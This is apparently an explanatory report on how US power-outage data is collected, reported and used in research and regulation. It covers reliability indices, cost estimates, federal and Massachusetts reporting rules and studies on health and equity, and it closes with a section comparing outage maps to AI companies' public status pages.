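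Customers in Puerto Rico lost an average of 59 hours of power in 2025. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) attributes 23 of those hours to major events, such as storms. The other 36 hours, 19% more than in 2024, came from interruptions on ordinary days, so better storm preparation alone would not prevent most of the lost hours.

One weakness of the rule is that it uses only the average across the whole utility. If a utility has 5 million customers and a threshold of 3.4 minutes, a 24-hour outage in a town of 10,000 customers adds 2.9 minutes to the day's SAIDI. The day counts as routine unless outages elsewhere are worse than usual.

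A catastrophe also stays in the five-year history and raises the threshold for later years, so some bad days that would have qualified as major event days no longer do. IEEE's working group looked for a way to remove catastrophes from the calculation but found none that suited every utility, and left the decision to utilities and regulators.

The adjusted figures are also a poor guide to what customers went through, because they leave out major event days. IEEE tells utilities to analyze and report those days separately rather than ignore them. In South Carolina, where Hurricane Helene struck in 2024, the average customer spent nearly 53 hours without power that year, which would matter to someone there deciding whether to buy a generator.

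Separating major events from other outages has helped researchers study long-term trends. Eto reports that US reliability has been getting worse because major events have become more frequent or severe. But to study other changes, such as aging equipment, researchers also need to account for ordinary weather. Dunn and colleagues argue that yearly figures for a whole utility are too coarse for this. A windstorm may last an afternoon and cross only a few counties, so the outage data need similar detail.

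### Estimates that depend on the details

Governments and utilities use estimates of what interruptions cost to decide how much to spend on preventing them. *Improving the Estimated Cost of Sustained Power Interruptions to Electricity Customers* (LaCommare, Eto and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest example of granular data changing such an estimate. For each region and type of customer, the paper multiplies the number of customers by the number of interruptions a year and the cost of each interruption, with an allowance for customers who have backup generators.

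The team's previous estimate, from 2006, was $26 billion a year, or $35 billion in 2015 dollars. For that estimate, the team had assumed that every interruption was equally long. In the new study, they updated one input at a time, so the effect of each is visible. The last update replaced the single average duration with a realistic mix of short and long interruptions, derived from live outage information from as many as 40 utilities. This lowered the estimate from $62 billion to $44 billion, a drop of 29%.

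Better averages changed the estimate even more. The 2006 study had relied on a small collection of public figures for SAIFI and SAIDI. When LaCommare and colleagues replaced them with averages from 434 utilities that reported to EIA, the estimate rose from $30 billion to $75 billion. Averages that cover the whole country can therefore improve an estimate more than detailed records from a few places, at least when the old averages were poor.

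The mix of durations matters because the cost of an interruption does not rise in proportion to its length. Eto estimates that an afternoon interruption costs a medium or large business $15,709 for 30 minutes, $20,360 for one hour, $59,188 for four hours and $93,890 for eight. Suppose four such businesses lose power for one hour and three lose it for eight, an average of four hours. Their combined cost is $363,110. Using the four-hour cost for all seven gives $414,316, which is 14% too high.

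Using the average can also understate the cost. If six of the businesses lose power for 30 minutes and one loses it for four hours, the average is one hour and the true cost is $153,442. Using the one-hour cost for all seven gives $142,520, which is 7% too low.

Dunn and colleagues noted that using the average overstates the damage from the 70% of interruptions that are shorter than average and understates it for the rest, potentially by orders of magnitude. They considered it unclear whether more granular data would raise or lower the total in earlier studies, even though all four had worked on the estimate that fell to $44 billion.

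Part of the uncertainty was about very long interruptions, because the cost formulas in earlier studies were valid only up to eight hours. Berkeley Lab, the national laboratory behind both studies, has since updated its public cost calculator, which covers interruptions of up to 24 hours. It also built a separate model for widespread outages lasting from a day to two weeks. For the territory of Commonwealth Edison, the largest utility in Illinois, the model estimates an economic loss of $1.8 billion for one day, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for 14 days. The loss per day falls as the outage goes on, so multiplying the one-day figure by 14 would greatly overstate the two-week loss.

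The time of day also affects the cost. By Eto's figures, an hour without power costs a small business $818 in the afternoon but $431 in the evening. Earlier cost studies assumed that interruptions were spread evenly over time, but Dunn and colleagues found that the western utility's were not.

Outage maps also usually don't show who lost power. LaCommare and colleagues attributed about 97% of the national cost of interruptions to businesses and industry, although 87% of customers are households. If industrial customers typically get their power back sooner than households do, the national cost estimate should be lower. There is some evidence that the kind of customer nearby affects how long an interruption lasts. Dunn and colleagues cite a study by Maliszewski and Perrings that used a utility's private records and found that homes near hospitals had shorter interruptions than similar homes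 elsewhere.

County data lets researchers see where the costs fall. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* combined county outage data from EAGLE-I with data on incomes, local industry and electricity use. It covers only major outages, which affected at least 30,000 customers or 15% of a county's customers, whichever was less. These cost an average of $67 billion a year from 2018 to 2024, and $121 billion in 2024. In one rural county in South Carolina, each outage cost the average business or other non-residential customer $140,000. The national average for commercial and industrial customers in 2024 was $6,031.

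Such differences matter when a utility decides whether to bury its power lines, which protects them from wind and trees but is expensive. Dunn and colleagues discuss a cost-benefit study by Larsen, which found that burying lines was usually worthwhile in cities but not in the countryside. Larsen assumed that all customers of a utility waited equally long for power to return. If interruptions in cities are shorter, burying lines there prevents less damage than the study estimated. But cities have more businesses, which lose much more per hour than households do, so the benefit could be larger than estimated. Dunn and colleagues offer both possibilities as hypotheticals and do not calculate which effect is larger. Calculating this would require records of where interruptions happen, how long they last and what kinds of customers they affect.

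## What the law makes utilities report, and who may see it

In Massachusetts, private utilities must report where each sustained interruption happened, how long it lasted and the main type of customer it affected, and anyone can download the yearly files. Federally required reports are much less useful for studying ordinary interruptions, because one form covers only large or suspicious events and the other collects yearly averages.

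### Federal reports of large and suspicious events

Form DOE-417, which many researchers still call by its older name, OE-417, is mandatory under a 1974 energy law. *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417* lists its filers as utilities, balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand equal across a region), reliability coordinators and some power producers.

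The form lists 26 criteria. Some, like the 50,000-customer threshold, concern the size of an outage. Others concern threats to the grid, so a company may have to report an event even if nobody lost power. The American Public Power Association, a trade group, says the latest version of the form added one of these, the uncontrolled loss of 500 megawatts or more for over 30 minutes from sources such as solar farms and batteries.

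A company must file its first report within one or six hours, depending on the event. Earlier Department of Energy instructions gave companies until the end of the next calendar day to report some events. Within 72 hours, the company must update its first report and complete the rest of the form. According to the Department of Energy's *Form DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, each response takes about 1.8 hours. A company that fails to file risks civil penalties and criminal fines, and knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime.

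The Department of Energy publishes one row of basic facts for each event, including the peak demand lost and the criterion it met, but some of these facts can be missing. The department's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019) lists start and end times and 133,200 customers for a January storm in the Carolinas, but gives the demand lost as "Unknown". The next row records little more than a physical attack in Michigan, with the end time, demand lost and number of customers all unknown. In 2024 the department added subcategories for attacks involving gunfire, arson and explosives to the form.

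The threat of prosecution has not kept errors out of the records. In *U.S. Power Resilience for 2002–2019*, Ankit, Miles and colleagues (2021) compiled 18 years of these reports and found some events recorded as ending before they began and others as affecting a negative number of customers. Where a company had apparently confused a.m. and p.m., the team checked news stories and corrected the time. They treated negative customer counts as typing errors and deleted rows with no count, which would exclude rows like the one for the Michigan attack.

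The size criterion is a bigger problem for anyone comparing places, because a storm in a state with few people has to cut off a much larger share of customers to reach the 50,000-customer threshold than a storm in Florida or Texas does. Ankit and colleagues took a lack of federal reports as a sign of a robust grid, and ranked Alaska, West Virginia, Montana, Wyoming, South Dakota and Nebraska as the most resilient states since 2010, but all six have small populations.

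Some utilities have too few customers to ever meet the 50,000-customer criterion. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) uses data from a Massachusetts utility with 30,743 customers. An outage across that utility's whole territory wouldn't meet the criterion, although it might meet another. The most significant storm in Massachusetts in 2025 cut off about 47,000 customers across the state at its peak, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, so it probably didn't meet the 50,000-customer criterion either.

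The federal reports are more useful for studying deliberate attacks, which companies may have to report no matter how few customers lose power. Ankit and colleagues counted 80 outages caused by human attacks in the western grid region, compared with 11 in a southeastern region with about the same number of customers. They suggested that western utilities might put less effort into prevention. Those utilities may instead be more likely to report vandalism, and researchers can't tell from the public fields which explanation is right.

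Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Event-correlated Outage Dataset in America* (2024) matches DOE-417 events by time and place to county outage counts from EAGLE-I, Oak Ridge's national archive of outage maps. The event type comes from a compulsory report, while most of the numbers on the outage's size over time come from web pages that utilities chose to post.

### Yearly averages on form EIA-861

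Utilities report SAIFI, SAIDI and CAIDI on form EIA-861, a yearly survey that also covers their sales, revenue and customer numbers. The survey is mandatory, but utilities must include reliability figures only if they calculate them, which probably explains why Dunn and colleagues called this reporting voluntary and other sources do not. No federal rule requires utilities to calculate these averages. Ankit and colleagues cite a January 2017 figure that only 33% of utilities reported SAIDI and SAIFI. Those utilities probably served a much larger share of customers, because large utilities usually calculate them.

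The results take a long time to be published. In September 2023, Axios' *Massachusetts' average electrical outages grows* reported that the average customer in the state had gone 8.7 hours without power in 2021, then the latest year with data, up from 5.3 hours in 2020 and 7.1 in 2013.

Axios also noted a large spike in 2018, the year of the Merrimack Valley gas explosions, when 18,000 homes were without power at one point. A yearly average can't show whether the explosions caused much of it, but the records Massachusetts collects on individual interruptions suggest a different cause.

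### How Massachusetts came to publish individual interruptions

A Massachusetts law, *Section 85B*, requires electric companies to file an emergency response plan by May 15 each year. Investor-owned companies that miss the deadline face a fine of $500 a day. The state's utility regulator, rather than this law, requires a list of past interruptions.

The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Revised Emergency Response Plan Guidelines for Electric Companies* (2015) keeps an existing requirement that companies report every sustained interruption, meaning all but the briefest. It also requires each company to file the previous year's reports with its plan, compiled in a working Excel spreadsheet on a compact disc.

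Each report has 37 fields. They include the town and street, the substation and circuit, when the power went off and came back, the number of customers affected, the cause, the equipment that failed and the weather. One field shows whether the affected customers were mainly residential, commercial, industrial or a mix, and another shows whether a critical facility lost power. A researcher could use these fields to study whether outages involving hospitals are shorter than others. Maliszewski and Perrings needed a utility's private records to study that question.

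The order also suggests which reports companies find burdensome. They objected to filing updates every eight hours before a storm, preparing a summary within 14 days after one, and counting calls about broken poles, which they did not track. The department relaxed the first requirement and dropped the other two. The order records no objection to the yearly spreadsheet, perhaps because the companies had already written the reports and only had to combine them.

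The public can get the spreadsheets because the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities posts the yearly filings in its online file room. *View and report power outages* explains how to find them by docket number. For example, the 2016 interruptions in Unitil's territory are under 17-ERP-08. Section 85B protects confidential and competitively sensitive parts of the plans, but the department still directs the public to the interruption data. The guidelines are meant to prepare utilities for emergencies, but researchers also benefit because the filings are public.

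The records leave out towns with municipal utilities because the guidelines cover only investor-owned companies. The department's website gives 2016 as the first year with Excel files, although Ahmad and Dobson worked with records going back to 2013. The yearly filings continue, and National Grid submitted its latest plan on May 15, 2026, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Notice of Filing and Request for Comments* (2026).

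Each company must keep live information on its planned and unplanned outages, which department staff can open through a secure online system. This includes each outage's location, the number of customers affected, the likely cause, any injuries and whether a critical facility is involved. The public has to wait for the yearly files, so it gets the detailed record of a January interruption about 16 months later, if the company files on the May deadline.

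The regulator also uses detailed outage figures to penalize companies. In March 2025 it fined National Grid's main Massachusetts company about $15.1 million for its performance in 2023. About $9.4 million of that was for the frequency and duration of outages on individual circuits. No part of the fine was for the company's utility-wide averages, SAIFI and SAIDI, so a regulator that looked only at those would have had no reason to impose the $9.4 million.

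Penalties like these give companies a motive to make their records look good, which is partly why it helps that the state can punish inaccurate reporting. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *220 CMR 19.00* requires companies to keep accurate storm data. A violation can cost up to $250,000 a day, with a limit of $20 million for a related series of violations.

Massachusetts also comes close to requiring an outage map. During an emergency, Section 85B requires companies to post estimated restoration times on a public website three times a day. The rule doesn't quite contradict Dunn and colleagues, who knew of no rule requiring the maps, because a company could comply by posting a list of towns and times. Such a list would be of little use for building an outage archive.

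### What researchers did with the Massachusetts records

Ahmad and Dobson used the records from 2013 to 2023 to reconstruct storms from thousands of separate outages. Their method in *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data* has three steps:

1. Take the start and end of each outage. If it lasted more than three hours, count only the first three for this purpose, so that one slow repair doesn't tie together unrelated outages.
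2. Link any two outages that overlap in time and are no more than 10 kilometers apart.
3. Treat all the outages connected by a chain of links as one event.

If a storm moves east across the state, its first and last outages may be far apart and not overlap in time, but the outages in between connect them. The distance limit matters because a large area nearly always has an outage somewhere. In one case, grouping by time alone put 1,266 outages into a single event, while adding the distance limit split them into 174 events.

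The ten largest events all matched known storms. Three of the four largest were nor'easters (a type of coastal storm) that struck within two weeks in March 2018 and together caused 16,161 outages. They are a much more likely explanation for the 2018 spike than the gas explosions. The largest event, with 7,511 outages, was a nor'easter in October 2021, which helps explain why that year's average was so high.

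In their 2026 paper, Ahmad and Dobson used the public records to address a weakness of SAIDI. With major storms included, SAIDI jumps around from year to year, but without them it says nothing about how a utility copes with storms. Their alternative is the System Average Large Event Duration Index, or SALEDI. For each event *i*, they divide the customer-minutes lost by the number of customers the utility serves, which gives *M*ᵢ. They then choose a threshold, *M*, above which an event counts as large. Over *Y* years:

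SALEDI = (1/*Y*) × Σ ln(*M*ᵢ / *M*)

The sum covers only the large events. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 minutes and a utility has three large events in a year, which leave the average customer without power for 0.5, 2.5 and 25 minutes. The plain total is 28 minutes, and SALEDI is ln 2 + ln 10 + ln 100, or about 7.6. If the worst storm had caused 50 minutes instead of 25, the total would nearly double to 53 minutes, but SALEDI would rise only to 8.3. A gradual improvement is therefore much less likely to be hidden by one extreme storm.

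The logarithm also reduces the amount of data needed. Ahmad and Dobson estimate that 200 large events are enough to calculate SALEDI with a standard error of 10%, which takes three to five years of records at the three Massachusetts utilities they studied. Without the logarithm, similar accuracy would take from 800 to over 100,000 events, depending on the utility and the statistical model.

SALEDI was 26.7 for the utility serving mainly the Boston area, 55.9 for western Massachusetts and 93.7 for the north-central part of the state. The authors suggest that Boston's score may be lower because the area is heavily urban. Each utility also has its own threshold, and Boston's is the highest of the three, which lowers its score. The index is better suited to following one utility over time than to ranking several.

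Researchers can split SALEDI by cause because it is a sum and the Massachusetts records give a cause for each outage. This lets them see, for instance, whether tree trimming has reduced storm damage.

The study also shows how uneven access is elsewhere. Three of its five utilities are in the Massachusetts public records. A fourth, Muscatine Power and Water in Iowa, gave the researchers its data. The fifth is an anonymous utility in the Northeast, so outsiders can't check the result against its records.

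The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental advocacy group, has also used the Massachusetts files. Its *Not All Electrical Outages are Experienced Equally* analyzes 168,011 records from 2016 to 2021. Towns with environmental justice communities, a designation based on factors such as income and race, lost an average of 570 customer-hours per outage, compared with 505 statewide. In Holbrook, a town of 11,000 people, the average was 1,650.

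These figures are weaker evidence of unequal service than they may seem. Customer-hours depend on both how many customers lose power and how long the outage lasts, so a town whose circuits serve more homes can have a high average even if nobody waits longer for repairs. The records contain both numbers, so another researcher could separate the two effects. The analysis also found that weather, lightning and trees caused almost 30% of outages, and that contact with trees accounted for 59% of those.

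Researchers may not know about records they have a right to see. The foundation's researcher found the filings "unorganized and difficult to interpret" and thought nobody else had tried to analyze them. Dunn and colleagues did not include them among the three main public sources. Oak Ridge National Laboratory now lists them in a data catalog under the title *massachusetts historic power outages*, but users still have to look up each company and year by docket number.

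### Reports that stop at the regulator

Other states that require regular reports may not ask for the same detail. In New York, utilities file monthly figures for each operating area. *Information to be contained in reports*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires the number of interruptions by cause, the customer-hours lost, and the numbers of customers affected and served. These figures are more useful than a yearly average for the whole utility, but nobody could reconstruct a single interruption from them.

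New Jersey requires utilities to send quarterly reports, along with a spreadsheet on substation outages, to the energy division of the state's utility board within 60 days. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Quarterly reporting* excludes momentary interruptions and major events, so the quarterly reports omit the worst storms.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks, began requiring telephone companies to report large outages in the early 1990s, and the public could read the reports. In 2004, the FCC extended the requirement to wireless, cable and satellite companies. It also began to presume that the reports were confidential, after the Department of Homeland Security warned that terrorists could use them to find vulnerabilities in the networks.

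Companies still have to report outages. In general, an outage qualifies if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could deprive users of 900,000 minutes of service in total, for example if 30,000 users lose service for half an hour. In 2021 the FCC decided to let certain federal, state and tribal agencies read the reports if they agreed to keep them confidential. It did not create a similar way for independent researchers to read them.

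Security is a serious reason to withhold some of this information, and it may also come up with AI incident reports. The Department of Energy has the same concern about attacks on the grid, but it publishes the date, state and type of each event and withholds the narrative. Researchers lose a lot without the narratives, but they can still count events and compare them with other data, which they can't do with confidential telephone reports.

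Lawmakers who require a report must also decide how detailed it should be and who may read it. In Massachusetts, state staff can see a live record of outages, while the public can see only a yearly record of the same outages. The table compares these records with the others.

| Record | Does the law require it? | Is it granular? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon and Illinois utilities' own interruption records | Yes, but the rules only require utilities to keep them | Yes | The rules do not cover public disclosure |
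| EIA-861 yearly averages | Yes, for utilities that calculate them | No | Anyone |
| DOE-417 reports | Yes | Yes, but only for events that meet a criterion | Anyone for the basic facts; government for the withheld details |
| Massachusetts live outage system | Yes | Yes | Department staff |
| Massachusetts yearly spreadsheets | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| California's interim updates, from October 2027 | Yes | Yes | Commission staff |
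| Telephone outage reports, since 2004 | Yes | Yes, but only for large outages | The FCC and, since its 2021 decision, approved public agencies |
| Outage maps | Not by any rule Dunn and colleagues knew of | Often | Anyone, while the interruption lasts |

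## What the outage archives achieved and what they did not

Researchers have used outage archives to study hospital admissions, storm warnings and how long different neighborhoods wait for power after a disaster. There is much less evidence that this research changed what utilities or regulators do, and no good evidence that opening the data made power more reliable.

### Outages and health

Much of the early research on smaller outages and health came from New York, because the state's Department of Public Service supplied the data. Outage archives let researchers extend this work to most of the country. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* covers 2,447 counties, home to about 74% of the US population, from 2018 to 2020. It emphasizes outages of at least eight hours, which can endanger people who rely on powered medical equipment at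 home, and reports 17,484 of them.

Counties in the most socially vulnerable quarter, by an index that includes poverty and disability, had a median of three of these long outages a year, compared with one for counties in the least vulnerable quarter. But the counties where the most Medicare patients used medical equipment at home had fewer long outages than the rest.

Weather may explain part of the gap between vulnerable and less vulnerable counties. The comparison did not adjust for weather, and about 62% of the days on which a long outage began in a county also had severe or unusual weather there. *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state* did adjust for wind, rain and temperature. In that study, counties with poverty rates above about 15% were more likely to have an outage on a given day, but their outages did not last longer. Counties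 with the most adults with disabilities had longer outages. Neither link remained statistically significant when the analysis included eight more utilities with patchier data.

*The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026) is the largest health study to use outage data. It matched outages to the hospital records of more than 23 million people aged 65 and over. The study compared days in 2018 with other days that fell on the same weekday in the same month and county, adjusting for weather. It counted a county as exposed if at least 1% of its customers were without power for eight hours or more.

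Emergency admissions for cardiovascular disease were 2.0% higher the day after such an outage, and those for respiratory disease were 2.5% higher on the day of the outage. When at least 5% of customers lost power, the increases were 3.1% and 6.7%. McBrien and colleagues estimated that outages led to about 2,400 cardiovascular and 1,800 respiratory admissions a year among the people they studied. Based on the study's average admission rates, these were roughly 0.1% or less of all emergency admissions for each type of disease.

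The true effect could be larger, because up to 99% of customers in an "exposed" county may have had power all day, which tends to hide any effect. No finer national data existed. The team also had to drop 907 counties that were missing more than half of their outage data. Many were rural, so the results may not apply to rural counties.

Both national studies had to estimate how many electricity customers each county had, because the figures from PowerOutage.us were unreliable. The Washington team tested this method against numbers from utilities. In Ferry County, it gave 3,526 customers when the real number was 5,153. PowerOutage.us covered only about 1,828 of them, so an outage there would have had to affect nearly twice as many customers as it should to reach the 1% threshold.

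### Who waits longest after a disaster

County data can't show whether one neighborhood waits longer than another for power to return. When Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in August 2021, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, recorded the outages that the utility Entergy posted for each ZIP code, hourly for most of the day at first and three times a day by November. They counted a ZIP code as restored once no more than about 10% of its people were without power.

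Away from the coast, the median wait was two days longer in ZIP codes with larger Black populations and one day longer in poorer ones. On the coast, the median wait was a day longer in richer ZIP codes. The average waits differed by a day or less in each case, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

The team also wanted to study Winter Storm Uri, which left millions of Texans without power in February 2021, but the county archives were too coarse and it could not obtain other suitable outage data. It instead used anonymized phone activity, which drops when an area loses power, and checked that this activity tracked its outage data for Ida.

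The study found no significant difference by income or ethnicity across Harris County, which includes Houston. It then looked only at the hardest-hit census tracts, and the poorest quarter of these waited almost three days longer on average, a statistically significant difference. This is some evidence of unequal treatment, but searching within a subgroup after finding nothing overall makes a chance result more likely.

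### Early warnings

Free archives let people study a grid without asking permission. *Early-Warning of Thunderstorm-Driven Power Outages with a Two-Stage Machine Learning Model* (Stanishevska, 2025), a paper from a university in Norway, predicts outages in Michigan up to 48 hours ahead. It uses airport weather reports and EAGLE-I, Oak Ridge's national outage archive. The model first estimates whether an hour will be routine. If not, a neural network predicts how many customers will be without power.

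Stanishevska held back the summer of 2022 for testing. That summer had four peaks with at least 50,000 customers without power across the state. The full model caught three of them, and a simpler version caught two. The published accuracy scores imply two false alarms for the full model and one for the simpler version. A warning counted as correct if it fell within 48 hours of the peak, which is generous. With only four peaks, the full model's advantage also rests on a single storm.

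Salvaña and Tangonan (2025), in *Predicting Power Grid Failures Using Self-Organized Criticality*, made the bolder claim that EAGLE-I data had given 6 to 12 months' warning of the 2021 winter crisis in Texas. They assumed that outage sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of an outage affecting *x* customers is proportional to *x*^(−α). A smaller α means that large outages are more common relative to small ones. They estimated α every 30 days from the previous 180 days of data. It fell from 1.45 in 2018 to 0.95 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2021.

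This is weak evidence, because the pattern was found after the crisis and the paper examines only one such disaster. The exponent had also dropped below 1 at other times. EAGLE-I was adding utilities during these years, which could have changed the mix of outage sizes.

Their reason for treating 1 as the danger line is also mathematically wrong. They say the average outage size is finite when α is above 1 and infinite when it is below. But the average depends on the integral of *x* × *x*^(−α), or *x*^(1−α), up to infinity, which is finite only if α is greater than 2. All their estimates of α were between about 0.6 and 1.6, so their formula gives an infinite average throughout, including in the calm years. The real average is always finite, because no outage can affect more customers than the grid has.

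### Checking utilities by probing the internet

Dunn and colleagues could check their archive only against figures from the same utility. Bayat, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Down for Failure*, found a way to detect outages without using a utility's data at all. Most home internet connections stop working when the power fails, so a computer elsewhere can send a short message to a home's internet address and see whether it answers. Their system works as follows:

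1. It starts with a list of about 200 million US residential addresses and contacts them every six hours.
2. It gives each address a reliability score, starting at 0.5. After each message, the new score is 0.99 times the old one, plus 0.01 if the address answered.
3. In each county, it picks a small sample that favors addresses with high scores, and contacts them every two to ten minutes.
4. If far fewer answer than their scores predict, it checks each internet provider separately. It reports a power outage only if all the providers are affected, since a technical fault would usually hit just one.

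The team compared the results with utility data from PowerOutage.us during Hurricane Florence, which hit the Carolinas in September 2018. On average, the two sources agreed about 90% of the time on which counties had major outages. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the figure includes counties where neither source showed a major outage and allows the timing to differ by up to six hours.

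The utility data and the internet data disagreed in some counties. In Columbus County, North Carolina, the utility data continued to show a major outage after home internet connections had come back. In Jones County, almost no internet addresses responded at the height of the storm, but the utility data did not show an outage of that size. Bayat and colleagues thought the utility data was probably wrong in both cases. They may be right about Columbus, since home connections rarely respond without power, although PowerOutage.us could have introduced the error when it copied the data. Jones is less clear, because people who evacuate may switch off their equipment, and storms can damage internet lines.

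The method is therefore a useful check on large outages, but it can't replace a utility's records. Columbus County had about 23,600 electricity customers, and the system was sampling 313 addresses there. If a fallen branch cut off 400 homes, on average only about five of the sampled addresses would stop answering, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The method also can't show why the power failed.

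### What stayed in the utilities' files

Because the archives rarely record causes, McBrien and colleagues could not separate planned outages, which people can prepare for if they know about them, from unplanned ones. The researchers knew when patients went to the hospital but not whether the hospital itself had lost power.

Repair decisions are also missing from the archives. Coleman and colleagues could describe the order in which utilities say they restore power, with hospitals and other critical services near the front, but outage maps don't show whether crews followed it. The Michigan Public Service Commission used a power that independent researchers lack when its *MPSC orders audit* (2022) directed the state's two largest electric utilities, DTE and Consumers Energy, to explain how they identify critical facilities and decide which to restore first. The commission also began the process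 of hiring an outside auditor to examine the utilities' equipment and operations.

Even basic coverage remained uneven. The national study of social vulnerability had no reliable data for any year for 98% of counties in Montana, 93% in Alaska and 72% in Utah. Researchers still have no general right to better records. McBrien and colleagues suggest working with utilities or using satellite images, while the Washington team wants more detailed public data, a requirement that utilities report how outages affect vulnerable groups, or both.

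### Who acted on the 2019 recommendation?

In a 2019 paper, Dunn and colleagues recommended making granular outage data more readily available, but left open whether everyone should get it or only researchers approved case by case. Since then, the federal government and Michigan have promoted more open outage data. None of the documents found in searches on these efforts, or on a similar one in Minnesota, mentioned the paper. The searches did not specifically target citations by regulators, so the paper's influence is unknown.

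The Outage Data Initiative Nationwide (ODIN) is a federal effort in which utilities voluntarily send live outage data to Oak Ridge in a standard format. The paper can't have prompted it, because ODIN's first phase produced a statewide outage map for Washington in 2018. In late 2022, the White House called on more utilities to join, and 35 made new commitments within three weeks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Takes Action to Improve Electricity Reliability Through Open Outage Data* (2022). That brought the network to more than 100 utilities serving 43 million customers, about a quarter of the US total.

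ODIN has grown slowly since then. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ODIN Webinar Feb 2026* (2026) gives a total of more than 155 utilities and 47 million customers, which suggests that most of the newcomers were small. Joining is optional, but one $2.5 billion government program listed ODIN membership as a factor in awarding grid resilience grants.

ODIN was built mainly for emergencies and does little to open records that were previously closed. It asks utilities for data they already share publicly, at county level or finer, with no customer information. Its listed subscribers are emergency managers, other utilities and operators of critical infrastructure. ODIN has a public feed, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ODIN Subscriber Guide* also describes a secured feed that users must request. Applicants send two sentences about how they will use the data. The ODIN team then decides whether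 to approve the request, so researchers may well get access but have no right to it.

A standard format should still make archives more accurate. EAGLE-I can now take in ODIN data, although Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the 2025 archive as data collected from utilities' public maps.

Michigan has come much closer to what Dunn and colleagues wanted. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *Customer outage history* says an order in March 2022 led to a new reporting template covering outages, restoration times, the cost of each storm, and monthly tree trimming. That September, the commission's *Commission addresses outages, utility response and customer data and privacy* (2022) called for data that people could combine with the state's map of environmental and social disadvantage.

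Since January 2023, Michigan utilities have had to report reliability monthly by circuit, ZIP code and census tract. Anyone can request the data, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC focus on reliability and resilience*. In July 2026 the commission put ZIP-code figures for DTE and Consumers Energy online, and its *MPSC expands transparent public access to detailed utility performance data* (2026) lists researchers among the intended users.

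These are still averages rather than granular records, but Dunn and colleagues had specifically suggested publishing reliability figures by ZIP code.

The regulator's stated reasons were large storms and concern about unequal service. Outside researchers were also criticizing unequal service. Canary Media's *Michigan regulators order DTE, Consumers to increase transparency around electric service reliability* describes a policy brief that accused DTE of "utility redlining", meaning that its upgrade plans favored wealthier parts of Detroit. The brief may have influenced the regulator, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

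The clearest case of research prompting a utility to act is in Minnesota. *Racial and Economic Disparities in Electric Reliability and Service Quality*, by Pradhan and Chan of the University of Minnesota, examined Xcel Energy's service by census block group. It found disparities in reliability, and it found that people of color were more likely to have their power shut off for unpaid bills. According to Jossi's *As utility shutoffs soar in Minnesota, Xcel Energy agrees to consumer protections*, Xcel agreed in response to pay for a one-year outside study of disparities in shutoffs and outages, and to do its own analysis of outages.

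Canary Media's *Minnesota advocates push for pause on utility shutoffs* reports that Pradhan and Chan used Xcel's interactive map of service quality, so they did not need an outage archive. Xcel produces the map, which is quite different from a live outage map, as part of an annual filing with the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. The commission also uses the map in setting performance-based rates. The best example of research leading to action therefore supports detailed regulatory reporting more than it supports copying public websites.

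Even in Minnesota, the findings mostly led to more research. According to the Star Tribune's *Xcel is cutting power to Minnesota homes in record numbers*, advocates cited them when they asked the state to pause shutoffs. Xcel argued that a pause could hurt low-income customers, and shutoffs continued to rise. The share of customers eligible for disconnection whom Xcel actually disconnected rose from under 10% to 29%. Those figures cover shutoffs for unpaid bills, so they don't show whether inequality in outages grew or shrank.

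### Did openness make power more reliable?

Publishing outage data could improve reliability. Customers who see that a nearby area has better service might press their utility to improve, or a regulator might notice a neglected circuit and order repairs. But to show that this happened, a study would need to compare utilities that published their data with similar ones that did not, before and after the change, and account for the weather. None of the studies discussed here does this.

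A simple comparison of Michigan's electric service before and after the state demanded more data would be misleading. The demand followed severe outages in 2021 and 2022, and service would probably look better after such an unusually bad period even if nothing else changed. Planet Detroit also reports that from 2026, the state is tying $10 million in rewards and penalties to targets such as shorter outages and fewer customers with repeated ones. DTE has separately promised to cut outages by 30% by 2029. If service improves, these measures could be the cause rather than the additional data.

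The early evidence is inconclusive. Nine days after the new website opened, the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Commission launches investigation into utility response to Fourth of July storms* (2026) reported more than 1,500 complaints about three utilities, many of them about slow repairs and inaccurate restoration estimates. But one storm is weak evidence of a long-term trend, and the website could hardly have changed the grid so quickly.

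The years 2023 to 2025 might allow a better test, because utilities were reporting detailed data and the new penalties had not begun. But the data for those years was available mainly on request, and the audit ordered in 2022 could also have influenced the two largest utilities.

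## What outsiders can learn about AI use without access to logs

The closest thing an AI company has to an outage map is its status page, a public web page showing whether its services are working. Companies keep these pages mainly for customers, but researchers can copy them without asking permission. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) did this for eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*.

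### What status pages record

Most outage maps show only current outages, but status pages also list past ones, so Chu and colleagues could collect years of records at once. Their software opened each page in an automated browser and saved everything posted up to the end of August 2024. This gave them a calendar of outages for each service and 542 reports on individual incidents.

A report can have up to five time-stamped stages: investigating, identified, monitoring, resolved and postmortem, a later explanation of what went wrong. During a major ChatGPT outage on April 10, 2024, complaints on Downdetector, a website where users report problems, began to climb at about 5:30 p.m. OpenAI started investigating at 5:56, found the problem at 8:39, had a fix in place ten minutes later and declared the outage over at 8:56. It posted an explanation a week later. By OpenAI's timestamps the outage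 lasted three hours, but the complaints suggest it began almost half an hour earlier.

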